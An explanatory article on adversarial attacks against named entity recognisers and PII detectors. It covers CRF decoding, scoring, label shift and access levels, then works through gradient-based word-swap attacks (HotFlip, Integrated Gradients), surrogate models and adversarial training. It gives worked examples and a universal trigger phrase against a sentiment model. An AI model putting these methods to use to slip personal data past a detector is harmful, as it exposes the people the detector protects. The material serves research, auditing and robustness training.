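# Adversarial attacks on named entity recognition and their need for access to model parameters

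## What does an entity recogniser compute, and what counts as a successful attack?

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organisation. A program that does this is called an entity recogniser. Search engines and translation systems use recognisers as components. Companies also run them over emails, support transcripts and logs to find personally identifiable information (PII), usually to remove it before storing or sharing the text. A recogniser used this way is called a PII detector.

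An adversarial attack on a recogniser is a small change to the text, often a single word or a few letters, that makes the recogniser get a name wrong that it had got right. Researchers have mostly developed such attacks on models that they hold on their own machines and can inspect in full. Customers of a commercial service can't inspect its model this way. Which attacks they or an outside auditor can still use depends on what the recogniser computes to reach its answer and how much of that computation the service exposes.

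### From a sentence to a list of entities

*Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) uses the example sentence "Mark Watney visited Mars", which contains two entities, a person and a place.

The recogniser first splits the sentence into tokens, which here are the four words, although newer models often split a rare word such as "Watney" into pieces. The recogniser then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers representing it. In the system of Lample and colleagues, part of the embedding comes from a lookup table of known words and part from the word's letters, so spelling still provides some evidence about a surname that isn't in the table.

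A neural network then combines each token's numbers with those of the tokens around it. Lample and colleagues ran one network over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left. The attack papers of the 2020s mostly use a transformer for this step, such as Google's language model BERT. In both cases, the numbers for "Mars" also depend on "visited", so changing one word can make the recogniser mislabel another.

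The last layer gives every token a score for every possible tag. B marks the first token of an entity, I marks a later token of the same entity, and O marks a token outside any entity. B and I also carry a type. The correct tags for the example are:

| Mark | Watney | visited | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-LOC |

Four entity types require nine tags (a B and an I for each type, plus O), so the recogniser computes 36 raw scores, called logits, for the four tokens. The softmax function turns each token's nine logits into probabilities that sum to one.

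The last step is decoding, which chooses one tag per token. The simplest rule picks the highest-scoring tag for each token without considering the tags chosen for its neighbours, so it can produce inconsistent tags. In an invented example, "Mark" scores 3.0 for B-PER and 1.0 for B-LOC, while "Watney" scores 1.8 for I-PER and 2.0 for I-LOC. The rule picks B-PER and then I-LOC, which tags the first word as the start of a person's name and the second as the continuation of a place name.

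A conditional random field (CRF) avoids this by scoring whole sequences of tags. It adds a learned table of transition scores, one for each pair of adjacent tags. For a sentence of *n* tokens, Lample and colleagues add up the logits of the chosen tags and the transition scores between them:

$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}L_t(y_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{n+1}T(y_{t-1}\to y_t)$$

*L* is a tag's logit at token *t*, and *T* is the score of moving from one tag to the next. An extra start tag and end tag mark the edges of the sentence. Suppose we score only the name, and a transition within it subtracts 10 points if it changes the entity type and adds 1 point if it doesn't. The sequence B-PER, I-PER then scores 3.0 + 1.8 + 1 = 5.8. The sequence B-LOC, I-LOC scores 4.0, and the inconsistent B-PER, I-LOC scores −5.0. The recogniser therefore tags the whole name as a person.

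With nine tags, a four-token sentence has 6,561 possible tag sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Because only adjacent tags interact, it can move through the sentence token by token and keep only the best path to each tag.

This coupling of tags protects against incoherent output, but it can also carry an error from one token to the next. Suppose a change elsewhere in the sentence raises the B-LOC score of "Mark" from 1.0 to 2.9. B-PER still scores higher for that token alone, but the full name now scores 5.9 as a location and 5.8 as a person, so the recogniser labels "Mark Watney" a location.

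A variant that needs less compute drops the learned table and forbids illegal transitions during the Viterbi search. Lester, Pressel and colleagues (2020) found in *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* that this recovers nearly all of the CRF's advantage on most of their datasets. Constrained decoding is still used in OpenAI Privacy Filter, a PII detector that runs a Viterbi search over 33 logits per token, which de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026).

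### How researchers score the output

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, set out the scoring rules of a competition that later work still follows. An entity in the output is correct only if it matches an entity in the answer key exactly, in both extent and type. Precision is the share of reported entities that are correct. Recall is the share of true entities that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

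$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Exact matching penalises small errors heavily. A recogniser that returns "Watney" as a person and "Mars" as a place has mislabelled one word out of four. But one of its two reported entities is wrong and one of the two true entities is missing, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%.

The 2003 competition's tagging convention used B only for the first token of an entity that directly follows another of the same type, and I for every other token inside an entity, so "Mark" would get I-PER. Two recognisers can therefore output different tags for the same entities, which is a good reason to compare entities rather than tags.

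Three datasets recur in the attack papers. CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories in English and newspaper articles in German, labelled with four entity types (person, location, organisation and miscellaneous). OntoNotes 5.0 (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, 2012) includes news, talk shows, telephone calls and web text in English, Chinese and Arabic, and marks 11 types of name and 7 types of value, such as dates and sums of money. W-NUT 2017 (Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*) collects rare and newly emerging names of six types from social media and web forums.

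The benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. The CRF recognisers that Lester and colleagues trained had an average F1 of 91.6% on CoNLL-2003, 87.4% on the English part of OntoNotes and 40.3% on W-NUT 2017. Replacing the CRF with a plain ban on illegal transitions changed F1 by less than 0.3 points on CoNLL-2003 and W-NUT and lowered it by 1.3 points on OntoNotes. A recogniser of that generation therefore made many mistakes on W-NUT even without an attack, and an experiment has to separate these from the mistakes that the attack caused.

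### Errors, and changes that move the right answer

*SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021), which presents a toolkit for attacking recognisers, defines an adversarial attack as a process that makes small changes to an input the model gets right to produce one it gets wrong. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states the underlying assumption that the changes should preserve the text's meaning and therefore its correct label, since otherwise a new output could be correct.

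A recogniser can make four kinds of error. It can miss an entity, as when Simoncini and Spanakis changed "standings" to "ranking" and their model no longer recognised "Super G", a ski event, as a name. The other three kinds occurred without any attack in the systems that Derczynski and colleagues compared. Some systems gave an entity the wrong type, labelling a village in Kashmir as a corporation or a person. Some got an entity's boundary wrong, tagging only "Andrew" in "Andrew Little". Others tagged something that was not an entity, such as the ordinary word "swift", probably because Taylor Swift was so common in the datasets of the time.

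For a PII detector, these errors have different consequences. A missed name stays in the document, and a boundary error may leave a surname behind. An invented entity causes the software to remove harmless text. A wrong type may do no damage if the software blacks out every type alike.

Researchers also distinguish entity attacks, which change the words of the entity itself, from context attacks, which change words outside it. *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) does both. It swaps an entity for another of the same class from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and uses a language model to substitute words in the surrounding text.

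Keeping the correct answer fixed is much harder in NER than in sentence classification, where most text attacks began. A film review has one label, positive or negative, which usually stays correct when a word is replaced. In NER every token has a label, and any edit may make one of those labels wrong. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) named this problem label shift in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* and designed their Virtual Boundary Attack to avoid it.

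Their example begins with the phrase "Ceremony for the 2000 Sydney Paralympics", in which Sydney is a place. An automated attack changed this to "Tournament for the 2000 soccer Paralympics", and the loss of the place name counted as a success. But soccer is not a place, so a recogniser is correct to stop reporting one. An attack can also add an entity. In a Chinese sentence about world peace, the attack replaced "world" with the abbreviation for the World Trade Organization, so a recogniser that then reports an organisation is also correct.

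Label shift can affect words that the attack did not change. Lester and colleagues point out that "Chicago" is part of a location in "the Chicago River" and part of an organisation in "the Chicago Bears", so replacing "River" with "Bears" also changes the correct tag of "Chicago". An attack that changes only the context around an entity can cause label shift too. Derczynski and colleagues note that the White House can be a place or an organisation. It is a place when tourists photograph it and an organisation when reporters quote it, so the correct tag depends on the surrounding words.

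As a precaution, Simoncini and Spanakis forbid changes to entity words in their word-replacement attacks and reject any substitute that is itself a name, such as "Amsterdam". When an attack inserts a word, their program automatically labels it O. Such filters would have stopped the Sydney case, but they cannot detect whether "the White House" still means the building. Somebody has to read the sentence to check that. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues criticise existing methods because their examples often no longer mean the same as the original. Unless people have checked the altered sentences, a published success rate is best read as an upper limit on the rate of genuine errors of the kind it counts.

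### Counting successes

Each paper also has to decide which errors to count. Simoncini and Spanakis guide their attacks with a score averaged over the tokens of the true entities. A token scores 1 if the model tags it wrongly and 1 − *p* if the model still tags it correctly, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct tag.

Suppose the correct tags of "Mark", "Watney" and "Mars" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. If changing "visited" lowers the probability for "Mars" to 0.4, which is still the highest of the nine, the output stays the same but the score rises to 0.3. The higher score indicates that the change is promising.

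Tokens outside the true entities don't count towards the score, so an attack gets no credit for making the recogniser invent an entity. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by saying that the CoNLL-2003 metrics consider only the true entities. This is true of recall but not of precision, which Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder compute over the entities the system reports, so each invented entity lowers it. Because the score doesn't reward invented entities, the attack's results give the owner of a PII detector little information about needless deletions.

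Simoncini and Spanakis also offer a stricter version that does not count a flip between B and I of the same type as a success. In their example, changing two numbers turns the tag of the football club Caen from B-ORG to I-ORG. This counts as a success under the looser version, though the model still labels Caen as an organisation. When Yang and colleagues re-ran two earlier attacks for comparison, they used an even looser criterion, counting any change in the predicted tags. They acknowledge that label shift makes the true success rates of those attacks lower than the ones they report.

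The attack success rate is the share of attacked sentences or entities on which the attack meets its paper's criterion. Simoncini and Spanakis count an attack on a sentence as successful if the recogniser gets at least one entity in it wrong. Yang and colleagues report one rate for sentences and separate rates for entities. The choice matters because if each entity had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, a sentence with three entities would have a 66% chance of containing at least one error.

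The denominator of the success rate can matter as much. Only 4,561 of the 9,479 sentences in Yang and colleagues' English OntoNotes test set contain an entity. If an attack needs an entity to work on, its success rate over all sentences would be less than half its rate over sentences with entities.

A success rate is also hard to interpret without the modification rate, which is the share of a sentence's tokens that the attack changes. An attack that may rewrite most of a sentence will often succeed, but this shows little about the recogniser's weaknesses. Changing one word modifies 25% of "Mark Watney visited Mars" and about 4% of an average OntoNotes sentence. The measure is crude, since a swapped letter and a new word each count as one changed token.

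### Four levels of access

An attacker can use a score that contains *p* only if they can see *p*. Attacks on recognisers differ in how much access to the model they need, and four levels of access cover the practical cases.

| Access | What the tester gets for "Mark Watney visited Mars" | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's parameters, and so every number in the computation | Compute gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change in each embedding on each logit |
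| Scores | The probabilities or logits of the tags | Try a change and see whether the correct tag has lost ground |
| Predictions only | "Mark Watney", person; "Mars", place | Try a change and see whether the answer flips |
| None | Nothing while preparing the test | Write altered sentences in advance, then run the finished set |

The usual terms don't clearly distinguish these levels. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Computing gradients requires less knowledge, since anyone who can run the model from its parameters can do it.

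Papers apply "black-box" to all levels of access below white-box. NIST uses the term for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, and divides those who can query the model into score-based attackers, who see confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attackers, who see only the final labels. Simoncini and Spanakis call their attacks black-box, although the attacks use the model's confidence scores. Li and colleagues would call the same attacks grey-box, because they reserve "black-box" for methods that use only final predictions. NIST, however, uses "grey-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

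An attack that a paper's title calls "black-box" may therefore depend on 36 probabilities for a four-word sentence. A customer cannot run it as published if the service returns only two names and their types.

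## Why does a gradient-based attack need the model's internals?

An attacker trying to fool a recogniser by changing one word can choose from tens of thousands of replacements, most of which won't fool it. White-box attacks shorten the search with a gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the model's error grows as each number in the word's embedding increases. Computing these slopes requires weights and intermediate values from every layer between the word and the output, which a service that accepts text and returns entities doesn't expose.

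### From the loss back to one word

Attackers usually measure the model's error with the loss, the same quantity that developers reduce during training. For a recogniser that chooses each tag separately, the loss is a sum over the tokens of the sentence:

$$J=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t(y_t)$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the correct tag of token *t*, and *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose that for the invented sentence "Lee visited Jordan" (Jordan being the country), the model gives the correct tags (B-PER, O and B-LOC) probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.90. The loss is then 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.17. If the probability of B-LOC for "Jordan" fell to 0.30, the loss would rise to 1.27.

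The attacker wants to know how the loss responds to the embedding of "visited". That embedding affects all three terms of the sum, because the network mixes information between tokens. Call the embedding of word *i* *e*<sub>i</sub>, the numbers leaving layer *k* *h*<sup>(k)</sup>, and the logits *L*. For a network of *K* layers, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as a product:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial L}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^{(K)}}\cdot\frac{\partial h^{(K)}}{\partial h^{(K-1)}}\cdots\frac{\partial h^{(1)}}{\partial e_i}$$

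A tester with score access can calculate the first factor. For each token and tag, it equals the model's probability for that tag, minus 1 if the tag is correct. For "Jordan", the value for the correct tag, B-LOC, is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. If B-PER has a probability of 0.06, its value is 0.06.

A tester without access to the model's internals cannot compute the other factors. Each one is a matrix describing how a layer's outputs depend on its inputs. If the last layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W* to get the logits, its factor is *W*. If an earlier layer multiplies by *W* and then applies a function such as tanh, its factor is *W* with each row scaled by the function's slope at the value this sentence produced for that row. The product therefore depends on the layers' weights and intermediate values, and a tester who lacks the weights of even one layer cannot calculate it.

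Software does this multiplication automatically. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that the program first runs the model forwards and stores the intermediate values, then works backwards from the output, applying the chain rule at each step. This backward pass gives the slopes for the weights, which developers use in training, and can also give the slopes for the input, which an attacker wants.

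### From a slope to a replacement word

A gradient describes tiny changes to an embedding, but an attacker can only swap one whole word for another. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, bridged this gap by treating the loss as a straight line between the old token and the new one. If *g* is the gradient at a word with embedding *e*, swapping in a word with embedding *e′* changes the loss by approximately

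$$g\cdot(e'-e)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads individual characters. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the embedding form of the estimate to search for short phrases that cause errors when added to almost any input. Recent papers still use the approach. Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking BERT*, rank the words of tweets by gradient to attack a sentiment model, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) builds on the method of Wallace and colleagues.

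Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "visited" have the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient (−0.8, 0.3), and consider two replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding *e′* | Difference *e′* − *e* | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| toured | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 |
| met | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

If the whole rise fell on "Jordan", "toured" would lower the probability of B-LOC from 0.90 to about 0.78, and "met" would lower it to about 0.30. The method therefore picks "met".

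In "Lee met Jordan", Jordan is most naturally a person, so a prediction that moves away from B-LOC is label shift, not an error. The gradient doesn't reflect this because the loss still uses the original sentence's labels. The attack therefore treats any drop in confidence in B-LOC as progress, whether or not B-LOC is still correct.

The same thing happens with real recognisers. In *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023) describe a sentence in which the word "rackets" helps to show that "Wilson" is an organisation. Replacing "rackets" with "guidance" changed the label of "Wilson" to person, which conflicts with the original answer key. To keep the key valid, they took replacements from a dictionary of synonyms or from a language model that fills in a blank based on the surrounding words. The second method offers less protection, since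 "met" also fits the blank in "Lee ___ Jordan".

Stricter filters leave the attacker far fewer replacements to choose from. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted their method to whole words in movie reviews, they required each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original and to have a very similar embedding. They also did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps allowed, they could make the classifier mislabel only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In the toy example, a filter like this might leave only "toured", with its estimated gain of 0.14.

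### What the shortcut saves

Suppose a recogniser has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and an attacker wants to replace one word in a 20-word sentence. Trying every word at every position means running the model 600,000 times, which would take almost 17 hours at ten queries per second.

With gradients, one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to rank all 600,000 swaps approximately. The backward pass takes little more computation than the forward pass. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle, which states that computing a function's gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, however many parameters it has. Each candidate at each position then needs only a dot product, and a computer can do these together as one matrix multiplication. For all the models that Wallace and colleagues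 attacked, scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than a forward pass.

The ranking is only approximate, because the loss curves between one word and the next. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist of 50 candidates for a position, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. The costs for the 20-word sentence compare as follows:

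| Search for the best single swap | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Try every word at every position | 600,000 | 0 |
| Rank by gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Rank by gradient, then test 50 words at each position | 1,001 | 1 |

Even with the extra checking, the gradient reduces the number of forward passes by a factor of about 600.

Gradients also save computation when the attacker changes several words. Each swap changes the sentence, so the attacker needs a new gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the *b* most promising versions of the text at each step. For up to *r* changes, this takes on the order of *b* × *r* forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every possible change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

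The straight-line estimate is most reliable when the new embedding is close to the old one. In the toy example, "toured" is 0.22 from "visited" and "met" is 1.41 away, so the estimate for "met" is larger but less reliable. For this reason, *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), which attacks translation systems, tests a rule that allows a word to be replaced only by one of its ten nearest neighbours. The rule also makes a change of meaning less likely but doesn't prevent it. In one example, the attack replaced the first word of a French sentence meaning "Why do this?" with the French for "interrogate".

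Some edits don't fit the formula. An inserted word, unlike a swapped one, has no earlier embedding to start from. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, allowed insertions and deletions only in the version of their attack that doesn't use gradients. They note that one could insert a random word and compute the gradient there, but this would not be the gradient of the insertion itself. Models that split words into pieces add another difficulty, because a new word may split into a different number of pieces, which changes the tokens on which the attacker based the calculation.

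### Finding the word that matters

HotFlip's estimate uses the slope at one point, which can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, even though lowering the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a recogniser is very confident about a tag, the slope can be close to zero at a word the tag depends on.

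Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the output under study, such as the probability of B-LOC for "Jordan". The input *x* holds the numbers in the sentence's embeddings, and *x′* is the baseline, which for text is usually a list of zeros. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real sentence. In the flat-function example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output.

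In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum:

$$\text{IG}_j(x)\approx(x_j-x'_j)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}$$

Each of the *m* steps requires a new gradient evaluation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The contributions should add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline, which provides a way to check the result. A word's score is the sum of the contributions of all the numbers in its embedding.

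This score helps an attacker decide which word to change but not what to replace it with. In *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2023) apply it to recognisers. They rank the words by Integrated Gradients and select the top one or three. If a selected word belongs to an entity, they look for substitutes of the same category in Wikidata. If it belongs to the context, they use a language model to fill the gap. In their workshop paper, they report that choosing words at random instead lowered the attack success rate by 5% on CoNLL-2003 and 10% on OntoNotes.

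Context words made up 83% of the words in CoNLL-2003 but 99% of those that Integrated Gradients ranked as most important. Jin and colleagues regarded this as a bias that would leave weaknesses in how recognisers handle names unexplored. To correct it, they trained another network to produce new embeddings for the entity words with as little information about the context as possible. This reduced the share of context words among the top-ranked words to 81%. This step also works on the model's embeddings, so it adds to the access that the attack requires.

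Chen and colleagues use a related method, Integrated Hessians, which measures how strongly a context word and an entity word interact. This suits a context attack better than a general measure of importance, because a word can strongly affect its own O tag but barely affect the tag of the name beside it.

### Passing through a conditional random field

With a CRF, the loss is not a simple sum over separate tokens. It compares the score of the correct sequence, *y*, with the scores of all possible sequences, *y′*:

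$$J=\log\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\text{score}(y')\big)-\text{score}(y)$$

A program can compute the first term without listing every sequence. The method is like the Viterbi algorithm, but it adds up the paths to each tag instead of keeping only the best. The computation is a loop of ordinary arithmetic, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* explains that the backward pass works through loops as well as single formulas.

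With a CRF, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is still the probability of that tag, minus 1 if the tag is correct. But the probability now comes from all the sequences that contain the tag, weighted by their scores. The chain rule then continues through the network's layers as it does without a CRF.

In the earlier "Mark Watney" example, "Watney" on its own scored 1.8 for I-PER and 2.0 for I-LOC. Without the CRF, softmax over these two tags gives I-PER a probability of 0.45, so the slope at that logit is −0.55. With the CRF, the person sequence scores 5.8 and the location sequence 4.0, while the mixed sequences score too low to matter. The probability of I-PER rises to 0.86, and the slope shrinks to −0.14. The first name and the transition table support the person tag, so a small change to the surname's own logit has less effect. A tester who had all the network's weights but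 not the transition table would therefore get the wrong gradient.

Viterbi decoding doesn't give the attacker a useful gradient. Its output is a list of tags, which stays the same under small changes and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker instead differentiates the loss, then runs the decoder to check whether the entities have changed. Constrained decoding requires the same check because it may block a change that looked promising based on the loss.

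Jin and colleagues attacked a version of BERT with a CRF, and they also adapted their method to T5, a Google language model that writes its list of entities as text instead of outputting tags. They froze T5's encoder, the part that reads the input, added a layer that assigns tags, and trained the result with a CRF loss. They then computed word scores on this new recogniser. Only someone who has T5's parameters can modify the model this way.

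### Why text queries cannot measure the slope

A tester can estimate a gradient without knowing any weights by using the method of finite differences. The tester increases one number in the input by a small amount *h*, measures the change in the output, and divides that change by *h*. Repeating this for every number gives an estimate of the full gradient, but it is slow. The smaller standard version of BERT uses 768 numbers per embedding, so a 20-word sentence would take 15,361 forward passes, one for the original input and one for each number.

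The text interface, rather than speed, prevents a customer from using finite differences. The method requires an input such as (1.001, 0), slightly away from the embedding of "visited", and no word has that embedding. The customer can submit only words, which the service converts to embeddings internally. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, since the points along its path are mixtures of real embeddings and zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even the all-zero baseline is not a valid text input.

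Sending the model more sentences doesn't reveal its gradient. Suppose each embedding were a single number, *e*, and the vocabulary had only two words, at 0 and 1. One model's score is *e* and another's is *e*². Both return 0 for the first word and 1 for the second, so no text query can tell them apart. Yet at the second word, the first model's slope is 1 and the other's is 2. Text queries can't determine a real recogniser's gradient either, because words are isolated points in embedding space and the gradient depends on what the model does between them.

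A customer who sees scores can still measure the effect of a swap by making it. This measurement is exact, while HotFlip's is an estimate. But the customer would have to send "Lee met Jordan" to discover that "met" lowers the probability of B-LOC, and would have no gradient to suggest trying "met" first. Deleting each word in turn and watching the scores is a common substitute for ranking words by gradient.

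### Gradients without the weights

Papers on these attacks often define white-box access more broadly than the attacks require, as NIST does. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe it as complete knowledge of the model, and Zhang and colleagues include the model's outputs, gradients and parameters. But HotFlip's estimate contains only a gradient and some embeddings. Wallace and colleagues state the requirement more precisely as "white-box (gradient) access".

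In theory, the weights themselves are also unnecessary. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if their weights differ. Two networks compute the same function if their outputs are equal for every possible input, including embeddings that belong to no word. The weights are thus one way to obtain the gradient, and someone else could use them to compute it for the tester.

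A service could therefore make the attack possible while keeping its parameters secret. Returning only the gradient for each embedding would not be enough, because the tester would also need the embeddings of the candidate words, which are also parameters. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoid this in the original form of HotFlip by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and taking the gradient with respect to it. The gradient's entry for each word then equals *g* · *e*, where *e* is that word's embedding.

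In the toy example, the service would return −0.8 for "visited", −0.66 for "toured" and 0.3 for "met". Subtracting the value for "visited" from the other two gives 0.14 and 1.1, the same estimates as before, and the tester never sees an embedding. The tester would then send the best candidates to the service as ordinary text and check which entities it returned. The service wouldn't need the correct labels, because an attack starts from a sentence that the model gets right, so the service could compute the loss from its own predictions.

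For Integrated Gradients, the service itself would have to follow the path from the baseline and return the score for each word. A tester could use these scores to choose which words to change, and the replacements could come from another source, as they do in the attack by Jin and colleagues.

A provider could build such an interface but would have reasons to hesitate. It would help attackers and reveal information about the model. Each list of one-hot gradients is a different combination of the embedding table's columns, so a tester who collected enough lists could reconstruct the table up to a change of coordinates.

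The tester needs the gradients only while searching for an attack. Wallace and colleagues found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive movie reviews lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They used gradients averaged over batches of reviews to find the phrase, but anyone can now use it without gradients.

### How developers use the same access

A recogniser's developers always have white-box access, because they compute gradients at every step of training. Many use it for adversarial training, in which they attack the model while training it and add the altered examples to the training data.

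Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on texts altered using gradients. To save time, they computed one gradient for each training text and changed 20% of its characters at once. This training reduced their attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, and the error rate on unaltered texts fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on character changes made without gradients reduced the attack's success rate only to 96%. The 69% rate is still very high, which they attribute mainly to the final test's use of a beam search that was too slow to run during training.

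Developers can also alter embeddings directly, without finding a real word for each change. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) uses this approach to counter recognisers' tendency to label names by their appearance and not their context. One recogniser labelled the city of Gonzales as a person although the sentence clearly indicated a place. The method adds learned noise to the embeddings of entity words during training, so that the model has to rely more on the surrounding words.

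Jin and colleagues trained named entity recognisers on altered sentences made of real words. The recognisers' F1 under attack rose by about 8% on CoNLL-2003, 18% on OntoNotes and 4% on MultiCoNER, a dataset with 36 entity types.

Label shift can spoil this kind of training. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* tested translation models with unrestricted word swaps and with swaps of letters inside a word, which readers can usually still understand. Making three changes from a single gradient kept training time below twice the normal length. When the models trained only on altered sentences, unrestricted swaps made them worse at translating normal text, while letter swaps had little effect. This was probably because many of the unrestricted swaps changed the meaning, so the original translation was no longer correct. A recogniser trained on "Lee met Jordan"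 with Jordan still marked as a place would learn a mistake in the same way.

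## How much does the gradient add, and can another model supply it?

An attacker who can't compute a service's gradients can instead choose words at random or by a grammatical rule. They can also compute gradients on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and send the resulting sentences to the service. Two papers on entity recognisers compared random choice with gradients and found that attacks were only slightly less effective without gradients. Almost all the evidence on surrogates comes from models that assign one label to a whole text. For those models, attacks built on a surrogate often work on the hidden model too, but less well.

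### An attack in four steps

Jin and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the University of Illinois, illustrate their attack with the sentence "Ronaldo will play nine matches against Manchester United". They begin by separating the representations of entity words and context words, to correct the bias of Integrated Gradients towards context words. An encoder network compresses the entity words' embeddings, *E*, into a code. A decoder rebuilds embeddings *Ê* from the code, while a third network, the discriminator, uses the same code to guess the context words' embeddings, *C*. Its guess is *Ĉ*. Training minimises

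$$\mathcal{L}=\text{MSE}(E,\hat{E})-\beta\cdot\text{MSE}(C,\hat{C})$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and β is 0.5. The loss is low when the rebuilt embeddings are close to the originals and the discriminator guesses badly. The new embedding of "Ronaldo" should therefore keep the information about the name and lose whatever came from "play" and "matches".

Integrated Gradients then scores every word, and the attack selects up to three. To replace "Manchester United", the program finds the club's entry in Wikidata, looks up its category (association football club) and draws at most ten other clubs from it, such as Real Madrid. To replace "matches", it blanks out the word and takes the five best suggestions, including "games" and "contests", from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model.

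Finally, the program ranks the altered sentences by their similarity to the original, using Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The program keeps at most ten and runs the recogniser on them. The attack succeeds if the recogniser gets at least one entity wrong.

This filter compares whole sentences, so it doesn't check whether each tag is still correct. Some of the paper's examples look like genuine errors. Changing "the" to "my" before "China News program" made the recogniser label China News as a work of art instead of an organisation. But the success rates include any label shift that the filter let through.

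On CoNLL-2003, the attacked BERT model had an F1 of 98% before the attack. The results depended on how many words the attack could change:

| Maximum words changed | Attack success rate | F1 under attack | Modification rate | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 82% | 11% | 91% |
| 2 | 45% | 81% | 13% | 90% |
| 3 | 54% | 79% | 22% | 84% |

Bert-Attack, which reads the model's scores and not its gradients, succeeded on 44% of sentences when it also changed 22% of the tokens.

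On OntoNotes, Jin and colleagues compared their attack with RockNER, which alters sentences without consulting the model. The table gives the recognisers' F1, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Unaltered text | Context words only | Entity words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockNER | 90.6% | 85.8% | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | 90.3% | 79.6% | 51.1% | 47.5% |

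The gradient-based attack lowered F1 by a further 6 to 8 points, but the gradient may not account for the whole drop. RockNER generates its sentences in advance, while the attack by Jin and colleagues can test up to ten candidates on the recogniser and use one that works. Retrying can greatly increase the chance of success. For example, ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once 40% of the time.

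The attack needs white-box access because the formula for Integrated Gradients differentiates the model with respect to its input, although the paper introduces the method with the phrase "a black-box machine learning model".

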